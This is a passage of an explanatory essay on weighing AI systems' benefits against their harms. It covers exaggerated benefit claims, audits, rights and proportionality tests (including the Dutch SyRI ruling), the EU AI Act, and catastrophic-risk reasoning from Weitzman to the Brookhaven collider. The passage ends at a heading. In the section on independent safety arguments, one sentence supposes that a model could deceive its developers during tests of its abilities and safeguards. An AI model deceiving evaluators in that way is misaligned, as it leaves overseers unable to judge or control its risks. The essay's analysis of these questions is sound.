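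The evidence for AI's climate benefits is weaker. Joshi (2026), in *The AI Climate Hoax*, checked 154 claims by companies such as Google and Microsoft and by institutions such as the International Energy Agency. According to CAAD, a coalition against climate disinformation, 26% of the claims cited academic papers and 36% cited no evidence. Joshi found no case in which a consumer system such as ChatGPT or Gemini had substantially and verifiably cut emissions.

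CAAD and other campaign groups commissioned the audit, and its title shows their position. A claim without a citation may still be true. But a company that wants credit for a benefit should be able to cite some evidence that the product being assessed provides it. For example, forecasting software that helps a power grid use more wind energy does not justify releasing a chatbot.

### Critics and competitors can exaggerate harms

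The West Virginia dam case also included a harm that seemed smaller after more research. A fisheries professor warned that the lake would fill with zebra mussels, an invasive species, which would spread downstream with "devastating" effects. The Fourth Circuit ordered the Army Corps of Engineers to study this risk properly. After new research, the agencies predicted that the lake's calcium and pH would be too low to support many zebra mussels. Another expert disagreed, so the agencies planned to monitor the lake.

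Nothing suggests that the professor exaggerated on purpose, but some people have a motive to. A campaign group may raise more money by describing a bigger threat. An established company may welcome strict rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this pattern in 1983 with laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because they could sell alcohol while the shops were shut.

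A large AI developer that warns about its own technology could gain in the same way, and its warnings could also be right. A motive is a good reason to check someone's evidence, but you can't predict from the motive what the evidence will show.

Chance errors in estimates affect refusals too. A regulator that turns down the systems with the highest estimated harm will refuse some whose assessors happened to overestimate it. These mistakes are hard to detect, as with drugs that regulators delay, because nobody can observe the harm a refused system would have caused.

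### Are benefits easier to inflate than harms are to hide?

Exaggerated benefits are probably harder to expose than understated everyday harms. A developer can say its model will speed up medical research without naming a disease, and no patient will know that they missed a promised cure. Someone who loses their savings to AI-assisted fraud knows it, and may call a journalist or a lawyer.

Rare harms are much easier to hide. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe produces no victims in most years, and the developer may hold the only test results that reveal it. Past forecasts also give little reason to think that most of the error is in the benefits. In Flyvbjerg and Bester's data, planners' cost estimates were off by far more than their benefit estimates. A project's costs aren't the same as harm to outsiders, but sponsors want both to look small. In the Australian study of environmental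 predictions, forecasts that understated the damage were also further off than those that overstated it.

If a regulator stops considering benefits, developers still have a reason to skew their numbers, but they would do it entirely in the estimate of harm. Harm-only screening does give them fewer numbers to skew, and the regulator can concentrate its limited staff on checking that estimate.

### Which remedies work?

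Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend reference class forecasting. The forecaster collects similar past projects, works out how far their forecasts missed, and adjusts the new forecast accordingly. Guidance that Flyvbjerg helped write for the British transport department in 2004 told planners to add 40% to the estimated cost of a railway for an even chance of staying within budget, or 57% for an 80% chance. The method can correct for optimism, exaggeration and luck together, without anyone having to work out which caused the error.

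Sponsors can game a fixed adjustment. If they know the regulator will cut every benefit claim by a third, they can first raise their claims by half, which puts honest sponsors at a disadvantage. The regulator would have to keep comparing claims with results and punish the sponsors whose claims were furthest off.

There is now enough evidence on AI coding tools for a rough reference class. If a company claims that its new agent will greatly increase the number of code changes, a regulator could start from Demirer and colleagues' finding that releases rose by only a sixth as much as code changes did. But such figures go out of date quickly. A regulator who was still relying on METR's first trial in early 2026 would have counted AI's effect on coding as a harm. There is also no good reference class for a model that might transform medicine or cause a global catastrophe.

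Another remedy is to have someone independent estimate the benefits. This removes the motive to exaggerate, but independent estimators can still be too optimistic. The experts who predicted METR's first result had no stake in it and were still badly wrong. The professors who overstated the dam's benefits were also outsiders.

Independent estimators also need access. A METR team spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace, although the figure ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative,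 which Anthropic said it did to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check the conclusion.

A regulator could also require the same standard of proof for benefits and harms. A company that leaves out a possible attack as too speculative shouldn't be able to count an equally speculative cure, and its critics shouldn't be able to count the attack but leave out the cure. The regulator could grade every claim by whether it rests on a measured effect, a forecast or no evidence, and show how the result changes when the weakest claims are removed. Neither Anthropic's benefits chapter, which has no totals, nor California's ban on generic benefits goes this far.

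But the standard can't be proof from a trial, because trials miss rare catastrophes. Requiring such proof would exclude those catastrophes from the assessment while still counting benefits such as time saved on email. An equal standard has to allow careful reasoning about benefits and harms that nobody has measured, with the uncertainty stated.

Flyvbjerg and Bester also want forecasters to face lawsuits and penalties. The engineering company AECOM already agreed in 2015 to pay A$280 million to settle claims over its traffic forecasts for a road tunnel in Brisbane. It's unclear whether such cases make later forecasts more accurate. Forecasters who fear a lawsuit could become vaguer, and most of the predictions in the British study of environmental assessments were already impossible to test. Honest forecasters will also sometimes be wrong, so a fair penalty would depend on what the forecaster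 knew at the time, or on a pattern across many forecasts, rather than on one bad result.

Later audits are probably the most valuable remedy, because regulators need them to build a reference class and to identify habitual exaggerators. Auditors need a specific prediction to check, for example that a model will save each doctor in a group of hospitals three hours of paperwork a week.

The auditor should start work before the model's release. By the time METR ran its second study, AI tools were so popular that many programmers wouldn't work without them, even for pay. The model's developer could avoid this problem by choosing at random which hospitals get the model first and giving it to the others six months later. The auditor could then compare the two groups during those six months.

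## Can benefits to some people justify violating the rights of others?

Even if auditors confirm every benefit a developer claims, the people who benefit may not be the people who are harmed. The fictional model's net benefit of $33.7 billion a year combines companies' savings with fraud victims' losses, so each dollar gained cancels a dollar lost, regardless of who gained or lost it.

Anyone who subtracts harms from benefits assumes that both can be measured on a common scale, usually money, and that one person's gain can make up for another's loss. You can accept the first assumption and still reject the second. If a thief steals a bicycle worth $500 to its owner and $600 to the thief, total value rises by $100, but the owner still has a complaint.

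### The Kaldor-Hicks test

Economists usually defend offsetting with a test that Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers fully and still come out ahead, even if they never pay that compensation. The older Pareto test allows a change only if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off, and hardly any policy passes it.

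The hospital with the hiring software could pay $1,000 to each of the 200 older applicants it wrongly rejects and still keep $100,000 of its $300,000 in savings. If $1,000 would cover each applicant's loss, the software passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, even if the hospital pays the applicants nothing.

One practical reason not to insist on payment is that the hospital may be unable to tell which of its rejected applicants a recruiter would have interviewed. Hicks also expected that if a government applied the test to many policies, the losers from one would gain from others, and most people would come out ahead over time. That works only if losses are spread fairly evenly. If many employers buy similar software, the same older applicants could lose every time.

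The test also measures losses by what people would pay to avoid them or accept as compensation. A poor applicant may accept less money than a rich one for the same harm, so the test can undervalue harm to poor people.

### Values with no common scale

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described a test for whether two things can be measured on a common scale. Suppose a hospital manager compares $300,000 in savings with 200 wrongful rejections and can't say that either matters more. If they mattered exactly equally, another $100 in savings would make the savings matter more. But the manager would probably be just as unsure at $300,100. In that case, neither side is greater and they aren't equal, so they don't share a scale. Raz calls such options incommensurable and concludes that reason can't rank them.

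Ruth Chang, another philosopher, accepts that there may be no common scale but thinks people can still compare the options. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she considers whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to be, and a slight improvement to one wouldn't change that. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible painter. Chang imagines a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, from the terrible one to Michelangelo. It seems unlikely that one small step in the series makes comparison with Mozart impossible, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable but "on a par", a relation different from equality. Others, including John Broome, think the puzzle arises because "better" is vague.

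If Chang is right, the lack of a common scale hinders precise totals more than weighing in general. The manager can still work out that the savings exceed the harm only if each wrongful rejection counts for less than $1,500, and then consider whether that is plausible. The answer would be easy if the figure were $15, but reasonable people could disagree about $1,500, and a more exact calculation wouldn't help them.

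### Rights as limits on collective goals

Some objections to weighing benefits against harms would remain even if every benefit and harm had an agreed price. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin describes rights as "political trumps held by individuals". If you have a right to something, the government can't take it away just because society as a whole would be somewhat better off. A right that gave way whenever breaking it would do more good than harm overall would be useless when people need it most.

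Suppose the hospital found that it could save another $100,000 by rejecting every applicant over 50. If one of them complained of age discrimination, the hospital couldn't answer her complaint by showing that its patients gained more than she lost.

Dworkin thinks a government may override a right to protect other people's rights or to prevent a catastrophe. He also considers overriding a right for a clear and major public benefit, but says a right that can be overridden for that reason isn't among the most fundamental. His view therefore falls between weighing benefits against harms and assessing harms alone, since only very large benefits might count against a right.

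Both sides in a dispute can also have rights at stake. Neves (2023), in *The freedom to conduct a business as a driver for AI governance*, points out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business. A company that wants to sell hiring software can appeal to that right, so a court can't settle a dispute over the software just by saying that rights come first.

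### Who gets the benefits and who bears the risk?

Medicine and engineering weigh risks differently, as the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson explains in *Weighing Risks and Benefits* (2004). Conventional risk analysts subtract everyone's risks from everyone's benefits, which he calls collectivist weighing. Ethics committees that review clinical trials usually apply a stricter, individualist rule, under which each person's risk must be outweighed by benefits to that same person. Hansson thinks this difference grew out of tradition and social relations, not a comparison of the arguments.

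Suppose an AI shopping assistant is worth $100 a year to each of a million users, and criminals use it to defraud 10,000 people of $5,000 each. The benefits come to $100 million and the harm to $50 million, so a collectivist would accept it. For an individualist, it depends on who the victims are:

- If they are users, chosen at random, each user gets $100 and faces a 1% chance of losing $5,000, an expected loss of $50. The assistant passes.
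- If they all come from a group of 100,000 pensioners who don't use it, each pensioner gets nothing and faces a 10% chance of losing $5,000, an expected loss of $500. The assistant fails.

Applied literally, the individualist rule would forbid a great deal, including most factories with neighbours who never buy their products. Hansson proposed a compromise in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). Under his proposal, you start with a right not to be exposed to risk by others, but they may still expose you to a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to your advantage. For instance, drivers endanger you, but you are allowed to drive too, and you depend on goods that arrive by road.

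The compromise depends on how broadly someone defines the "system". If it covers only the shopping assistant, the pensioners get nothing from it and the developer can't justify the risk to them. If it covers all of AI, the developer can point to better medicines and cheaper goods, and almost any product will qualify. But Hansson's condition also requires fairness, and a system in which pensioners repeatedly bear the risk while others collect the gains isn't very fair.

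### Consent

A benefit doesn't always excuse a harm, even when the same person receives both. In a 1999 article on wrongful life, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin imagines a rich man who wants to give money to the people of a nearby island. He can't visit or contact them, so he drops gold cubes worth $5 million each from a plane, taking care not to hit anyone. One cube breaks a man's arm. The man keeps the gold and may even be glad it happened, but Shiffrin thinks the donor wronged him and owes him compensation.

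She contrasts this with a rescuer who does nothing wrong in breaking an unconscious person's arm, because that is the only way to save them from a greater harm. The gold is what Shiffrin calls a pure benefit, since the islanders were already comfortable and it didn't protect them from anything. On her view, preventing a greater harm can justify hurting someone who can't be asked, but a pure benefit can't.

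Much of what AI offers, such as entertainment or higher profits for a successful company, is a pure benefit in this sense, while a model that diagnoses cancer early prevents harm. If Shiffrin is right, an appraiser shouldn't treat the two as equivalent, even at the same dollar value. But her distinction doesn't settle cases where the people saved and the people harmed are different, since preventing harm to a patient doesn't obviously entitle a hospital to hurt a stranger.

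Consent could avoid the problem, but only some of the people affected can give it. A user can accept a chatbot's terms, but the victim of a fraud planned with it never had that choice. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. Philosophers in the social-contract tradition therefore often look for rules that people would have reason to accept, instead of requiring actual agreement. In *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, McCarthy holds that only some risks require the consent of the person exposed to them, and that someone who imposes a risk must at least sometimes compensate the person it harms.

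### Every policy puts some lives at risk

Cass Sunstein defends trade-offs by pointing out that people already accept many of them. In *Moral Heuristics* (2005), he observes that governments approve new highways knowing that people will die on them, and allow power stations knowing that the pollution will kill some people. Yet many people are outraged when a company calculates that some customers will die and sells the product anyway. Sunstein thinks the rule against knowingly causing death is a good one, but that these people are applying it to cases where it works badly.

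In *The Cost-Benefit Revolution* (2018), Cass Sunstein treats monetary totals as an imperfect guide to how a policy affects people's lives.

His argument rules out a right to be free of all risk. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, similarly calls it implausible to decide which probabilities of harm are acceptable without considering benefits. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, adds that people's freedom includes imposing some risk on others. People forbidden ever to endanger anyone couldn't drive, cook with gas or have visitors while they had a cold. He therefore recognises both a right not to be exposed to serious risks without sufficient reason and a right to act, within limits, in ways that create risks for others.

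But Sunstein's examples don't show that a government may trade away any right. Drivers have to obey speed limits and carry insurance, and their victims can sue. People can accept road deaths and still object when a city routes a highway through a minority neighbourhood because the land is cheap.

### What if a violation is only probable?

Most moral theories are about acts whose results are known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes a traditional division of labour in which moral philosophers judge those acts and leave the probabilities to decision theorists. This makes absolute rights hard to apply to AI systems, which mostly create a chance of violating a right.

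Frank Jackson and Michael Smith set out the difficulty in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). Suppose it is always wrong to kill an innocent person. A skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. You may shoot him if he is doing it on purpose, but not if he doesn't know he is doing it, and you can't be certain which. If any chance of innocence rules out shooting, the same principle would forbid nearly everything, including punishing criminals, since courts sometimes convict the wrong person.

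The obvious solution is a limit. Say you may shoot if the chance that the skier is innocent is below 5%. Now there are two skiers, each threatening a different group, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. You may shoot the first, and you may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one is innocent is

1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%

This is over the limit, so you may not shoot both. The rule permits each shot and forbids the pair.

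Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied in 2008 that rights belong to individuals, so the chance should be calculated separately for each person. Neither skier's risk rises above 4% just because there is another skier. This removes the contradiction but has an unattractive result for AI. Fraud software with a 4% chance of wrongly accusing each person it flags would meet the 5% limit whether it flagged 25 people or a million, even though flagging a million would lead to about 40,000 wrong accusations. A regulator that wants to protect rights therefore needs to consider the total number of people likely to be wronged as well as each person's risk.

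It may also be impossible to identify the victims. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), Hansson compares two chemicals, each of which harms five of the 1,000 people exposed to it. The first causes a cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises the number of leukaemia cases from 10 to 15, and no one can tell which five it caused. Societies generally spend much more to save people they can identify. Hansson finds this hard to defend, because the suffering seems to be the same.

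The hospital's software is like the second chemical. Statistics may show that it wrongly rejected about 200 older applicants without showing which ones. If a right protected only people who could prove they were personally wronged, the hospital could violate it 200 times without anyone having a claim.

### How courts test proportionality

Legal systems treat few rights as absolute. The European Convention on Human Rights allows no exceptions to its ban on torture, but it lets a government interfere with privacy for certain purposes if this is "necessary in a democratic society". Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places assess such interference with a proportionality test, which usually has four steps:

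1. Legitimate aim: the measure serves a purpose that can justify limiting the right.
2. Suitability: it can help to achieve that purpose.
3. Necessity: no less intrusive measure would work as well.
4. Balance: the purpose is important enough to justify this much interference.

The last step is a kind of weighing, and the legal scholar Stavros Tsakyrakis has attacked it for treating a right as one more interest to trade. But it differs from net-benefit appraisal because the government has to justify the interference, and some gains never count, such as the satisfaction a majority might get from excluding a minority. Judges also look at how badly the measure affects the individual. They don't usually add up small gains to millions of people until the sum is larger than one person's loss.

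A measure with a large net benefit can still fail the necessity step. Suppose a transport company could stop €10 million a year in fare-dodging either with cameras that identify every passenger or with ordinary ticket gates that cost slightly more. If the appraiser put a low price on privacy, the cameras would have the larger net benefit. A court would very likely still find them unnecessary, because the gates would achieve the same result with less intrusion on privacy.

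### The Dutch welfare-fraud system

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined up to 17 categories of personal data from different agencies, including records of work, housing and property. The software gave each person points for warning signs, with more for rarer ones, and officials considered investigating anyone who scored above a cut-off. Civil liberties groups sued. The Hague District Court's judgment, *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), follows the logic of the proportionality test.

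Nobody disputed that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The government cited €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud, and the court agreed that this was a pressing problem. The groups argued that SyRI's projects had produced no results, but the court replied that European case law didn't require the government to prove in advance that the system worked.

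Those sums measure the whole problem, not the amount SyRI would recover, which an economist would have needed to calculate a net benefit. Without that figure, the court still accepted the case for having such a system, so on this point the proportionality test required less evidence from the government than a net-benefit appraisal would have.

The government lost at the balancing step. It kept the risk model and the warning signs secret because it feared that people would change their behaviour to avoid detection, so The Hague District Court couldn't check how the system chose people. Officials could keep a report on someone for two years without telling them, and people who didn't know how the system had selected them could hardly defend themselves. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts, and the judges saw a risk that it would treat poverty or an immigrant background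 as a sign of fraud. They didn't find that this had happened, but they did find that nobody outside the government could tell whether it had.

No independent body reviewed projects before they began. The group that advised on them had no power to stop them, and its members came from agencies with an interest in catching fraud.

The court struck down the rules that authorised SyRI, and the government didn't appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued. But the judges didn't rule that risk profiling is always unlawful or order the government to publish its model. A new law with independent review and more openness might have satisfied the court.

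A net-benefit appraisal could easily have gone the other way. Suppose SyRI had recovered €20 million a year and cost €5 million a year to run, and an economist had valued the lost privacy at €10 a year for each of a million people. The net benefit would be €5 million a year, even though the model remained secret. Under proportionality, the judges would still have lacked the information they needed, even if SyRI had recovered much more money.

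### Does risk regulation suit rights?

The EU's AI Act tries to protect rights mainly with methods from product safety. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes the Act's rule on acceptable residual risk as "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Several legal scholars doubt that these methods are suited to protecting rights.

Kaminski (2023), in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, argues that risk regulation brings "policy baggage" from other fields. Regulators tend to assume that companies will use a technology, so they try to fix it and seldom consider whether anyone should use it at all. They concentrate on harms that are fairly easy to measure, such as identity theft, rather than harms like an insult to someone's dignity. They can also present a political choice as a technical one. For example, officials who set safe doses for people from animal studies long used a safety factor of 100,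 which looks scientific but reflects a judgment about how careful to be. Risk rules also often give injured people no compensation.

Smuha and Yeung, in *The European Union's AI Act*, add that chemicals and machines create dangers that engineers can observe and measure, while the meaning of a right depends on law and on the situation. They doubt anyone can turn "risk to fundamental rights" into a technical standard. The engineers who write such standards usually know little about human rights law, and most companies that sell high-risk systems can certify their own compliance. Smuha and Yeung cite a study of toys, which manufacturers can certify themselves in the EU but which need independent testing in the United States. Over two years, recalls were 9 to 20 times as frequent in the EU. The gap is worrying, though recalls also depend on how hard regulators look for bad toys.

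Kaminski herself states one of the other side's good arguments in Lawfare's *The Developing Law of AI Regulation*. AI can harm many people at once in ways that are hard to trace, so individual lawsuits often fail, as they would for the hospital's 200 unidentifiable applicants. An assessment done before the software is used can find the pattern of harm without identifying any victims.

In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, the legal scholars Henry Fraser and José-Miguel Bello y Villarino defend weighing benefits against harms openly. They report that when the European Commission insisted that makers of medical devices reduce risks as far as possible, regardless of economic considerations, some consultants advised companies that still wanted to consider costs to "create a separate document for that purpose". Forbidding companies to weigh costs may therefore only lead them to hide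 it. Fraser and Bello y Villarino also want regulators and the people affected to have a say in which risks are acceptable. This is close to the view of Smuha and Yeung, who object to leaving that judgment to the company.

Risk assessment and individual rights work best together, because each covers cases that the other misses. The AI Act partly combines them. Besides its risk rules, it lets people complain to a regulator and, for most high-risk systems, obtain an explanation of a decision that seriously affects them. At the hospital, an auditor could measure how often the software rejects qualified people over 50 and make the hospital fix it. But even if that rate were low, an applicant rejected because of her age would still need somewhere to take her complaint.

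## Does averaging work when the harm could be a catastrophe?

Auditors and courts can remedy many harms after they happen, such as age discrimination by a hospital, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Whoever approves a model therefore has to rely on an estimate made beforehand. Net-benefit appraisal averages over possible outcomes, so when the harm could be enormous, a modest change in the assessor's estimate can reverse the result.

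The fictional model passed its appraisal easily, with $40 billion a year in benefits and $5 billion in ordinary harm. The table varies only the number of deaths and keeps the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000.

| Deaths in the event | Expected cost per year | Net benefit per year | Yearly probability at which the net benefit is zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1.3 billion | $33.7 billion | 1 in 370 |
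| 10 million | $13 billion | $22 billion | 1 in 3,700 |
| 100 million | $130 billion | −$95 billion | 1 in 37,000 |
| 1 billion | $1.3 trillion | −$1.27 trillion | 1 in 370,000 |

The result turns negative at about 27 million deaths. The answer depends mainly on whether an AI-assisted epidemic would kill a million people or a billion, which nobody knows, so refining the $40 billion figure would help little. The value of $13 million per death is also doubtful at this scale, because it is meant for small reductions in risk. At that value, a billion deaths would cost $13 quadrillion, more than 100 times what the world produces in a year.

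### Why the expected loss can grow without limit

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) showed that more data may not solve this problem. Its result, which Weitzman called the "dismal theorem", starts from an ordinary forecast.

Suppose you forecast how much people will be able to consume in the distant future, and your uncertainty follows a bell curve. If you know how wide the curve is, extreme outcomes are so improbable that they hardly affect the average. For example, an outcome five standard deviations below the forecast has a probability of about 1 in 3.5 million. (The standard deviation is the usual measure of a curve's width.)

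In reality you don't know the width and have to estimate it from past observations, which seldom include rare disasters. A careful forecaster therefore averages over all the widths consistent with those observations, and the wider curves make extreme outcomes much more likely. If you estimated the width from ten observations, the probability of that same outcome would be about 1 in 3,700. Statisticians call this a fat tail, because the probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse.

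Losing $1,000 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, so as a disaster gets deeper, each further loss counts for more. In Weitzman's model, this weight eventually grows faster than the probability of the disaster falls. Deeper disasters therefore add more and more to the expected loss, and there is no upper limit on what people today should give up for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption. More observations make the tail of the probability distribution thinner, but no finite number makes it thin enough to create a limit.

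One answer is to cap the loss, as Weitzman himself does, since nothing can be worse than the end of life on Earth. The result then depends on the cap. In one of his examples, a society that values its survival at 1,000 times consumption per person would give up 83% of its consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If the multiple is 100, which is roughly what studies of ordinary risks to individuals imply, the same formula gives 33%, and nobody has a good way of choosing between the two multiples.

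Weitzman didn't think every imaginable disaster deserved this treatment. For example, the probability of a large asteroid impact is fairly well known, because astronomers know a lot about asteroids' orbits and past impacts. He listed "runaway computer systems" among the dangers that might compare with climate change, though his intuition in 2009 was that climate change was more worrying. Advanced AI now has the features that troubled him about climate change, since we have very little past experience with it and no agreed limit on the damage it could do. But he admitted he couldn't say how much extra caution his theorem justified.

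### Nordhaus's reply

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, accepts the mathematics of Weitzman's theorem but thinks it needs very strong assumptions, including that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. He imagines an asteroid that the world could deflect for $10 trillion. On Weitzman's assumption, the world should pay even if the chance of an impact were 1 in 10²⁰ or far smaller. If extinction is extremely but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is finite.

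The tail also has to be very fat compared with people's dislike of risk. Economists measure that dislike with a number, and Weitzman uses 2. In Nordhaus's simplified version of the theorem, the expected loss is unlimited only if this number is more than one above a second number, which measures how quickly the tail thins out. Nordhaus estimated the second number from falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and most of his estimates were between 2.3 and 4.5. If 3 is typical, the number for people's dislike of risk would have to exceed 4, which is higher than economists usually find.

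This evidence is weaker for AI than for an ordinary economic crisis. The slumps in the data hit single countries, such as Liberia, while the rest of the world could still trade with them and send aid. Losses from a disaster that struck every country at once might have a much fatter tail.

Nordhaus also points out that the theorem does not include the effects of any policy, and this omission matters more for a release decision. The expected loss from AI may be huge whatever one developer does, so the developer also needs to know how much risk its own model adds.

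Later work hasn't settled the dispute. In *Testing the dismal theorem*, Anthoff and Tol (2021) examined estimates of climate damage from three widely used economic models. Results from two of the models didn't support the theorem, but results from the third did at low discount rates.

Nordhaus gives good reasons to doubt that the expected loss is infinite, but they don't make averaging reliable. The conclusion still reverses even though every number in the table above is finite.

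### What if the safety argument is wrong?

The probability in the calculation has its own weakness. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, observe that when experts calculate the chance of a disaster, they give the chance that it happens if their argument is sound. The argument might contain a mistake. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

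P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the fictional model's 1 in 10,000 comes from a safety argument with a 5% chance of being wrong, and that the yearly risk is 1 in 100 if it is wrong. Then

P(X) = 0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000595

The risk is about 6 in 10,000, and most of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. For an event that kills a million people, the expected cost rises from $1.3 billion to $7.7 billion a year, so the model still passes. For one that kills 10 million, the cost rises from $13 billion to $77 billion, and the model now fails.

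Harm-only screening has the same problem. The developer could meet the limit in the earlier example by adding safeguards that appeared to cut the risk to just under 1 in 100,000. But if the chance of a mistake and its consequences stayed the same, the full probability, including the chance of a mistake, would still be about 5 in 10,000, or 50 times the limit. The developer would need a much more reliable argument, or safeguards that would still work if the main argument were wrong.

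The 5% chance of error is invented, but serious mistakes are common even when people are careful. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to have the force of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It reached 15 million because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a fisherman. In a milder example from AI, Anthropic discovered that its bioweapon filters had been off for millions of contractor chats.

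Mistakes can also make a risk look too high, but when the estimate is already tiny, almost any correction will raise it. Ord and colleagues also answer the objection that their method would forbid everything, because nobody can be certain that even dropping a pencil is harmless. They argue that if there is no plausible way for dropping the pencil to end the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out.

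The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each has a 5% chance of being wrong and the mistakes are independent, the chance that both are wrong is 0.25%, and the fictional model's risk falls to about 1.25 in 10,000. For AI, one argument might be that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and another that its safeguards would stop anyone from using that ability. The two arguments aren't independent if the model could deceive its developers in the tests of both its abilities and its safeguards.

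### The particle collider at Brookhaven

Physicists had to face these questions in 1999, before they switched on a collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. Some people feared it might create a strangelet, a hypothetical particle that could turn the matter around it into more of the same and eventually consume the Earth. Brookhaven asked a group of physicists to investigate, and a second group at the European laboratory CERN did its own analysis.

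According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), the Brookhaven group considered a strangelet disaster "firmly excluded" by theory, and thought the physical evidence decisively ruled it out too. The evidence was that the Moon has survived 4.5 billion years of cosmic rays, which produce similar collisions when they hit it.

The physical evidence gave only an upper limit on the risk. The CERN group calculated that the chance of a quick catastrophe over the collider's ten-year life was below 1 in 50 million, and called this a "safe and stringent" limit. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) multiplied this limit by the world's population of six billion and got an upper limit of 120 expected deaths. The Brookhaven group's most cautious limit, 1 in 100,000, gave 60,000. Kent argued that these limits weren't enough to show that the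 collider was safe, because nobody would have approved it if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people.

The leader of the CERN group called it "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. He had a point if he meant that the result wasn't a forecast, because the true risk could have been zero, as most physicists believed. But the group had presented its limit as reassuring on its own, and Kent was right that it wasn't. The Brookhaven group at first said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, its members removed the phrase and stopped judging whether their limits were acceptable. Kent found no sign that Brookhaven had sought new approval based on the revised report.

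Averaging was the more cautious method in this case. A 1 in 50 million chance sounds negligible, but multiplied by six billion lives it gives an average of 120 deaths. Kent compared the collider with British rules on nuclear waste, which allow a yearly chance of about 1 in a million of killing a handful of people. He argued that, to be consistent, the yearly chance of killing everyone should be far below 1 in 10¹⁵. He conceded that this might be too strict if the research had a small chance of leading to discoveries that saved many lives.

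The safety argument also had a gap. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, the physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can live only on a planet that has survived, so they would find their own planet intact even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk of less than 1 in a trillion a year.

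CERN's physicists made a stronger case for their next machine, the Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might create black holes. They argued that any such black holes would evaporate. If they didn't, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that got trapped in the Earth. And if black holes were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Each argument covered some of the risk that remained if the previous one was wrong. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), one of the physicists also spoke of a probability below 1 in 10⁴⁰, and nobody can be that sure they haven't made a mistake.

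Richard Posner, an American judge, discussed the Brookhaven collider in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One* that Posner thought a simple framework based on cost-benefit analysis could help governments deal with asteroids, colliders, climate change and bioterrorism. The Harvard Crimson reported that, on Posner's figures, the collider would cause 600 expected deaths over ten years, which implies a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone. A Harvard physicist told the newspaper that such analysis is useful only if the risk isn't zero. That is true, but the physicists' confidence that the risk was zero depended on their theory being right.

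Posner also suggested a kind of break-even analysis for cases where the probability is unknown. A million deaths, valued at $13 million each, would cost $13 trillion. If a developer refuses to spend $100 million a year on safeguards that would remove the danger, it is acting as if the yearly chance of those deaths were below 1 in 130,000. Its executives can then explain why they believe the chance is that low.

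### Choosing the option with the least bad worst case

Some people would not use averages when the harm could be a catastrophe. One alternative is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of releasing a model is a billion deaths and the worst result of refusing to release it is a loss of $40 billion, maximin favours refusal, and the assessor doesn't need to know how likely either result is.

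Cass Sunstein, a critic of strong precaution, thinks maximin is usually a terrible rule for regulators. In *Maximin* (2020), he defends it only when the worst cases are very bad and nobody can say how likely they are. Even then, he hesitates if avoiding them would be very expensive or would mean giving up a chance of extraordinary benefits.

The main objection to maximin is that it ignores everything except the worst case. It would reject the fictional model even if the chance of disaster were 1 in a trillion and the model cured most cancers. Like strong precaution, it gives no clear answer when refusing the model could also lead to disaster.

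### Avoiding ruin

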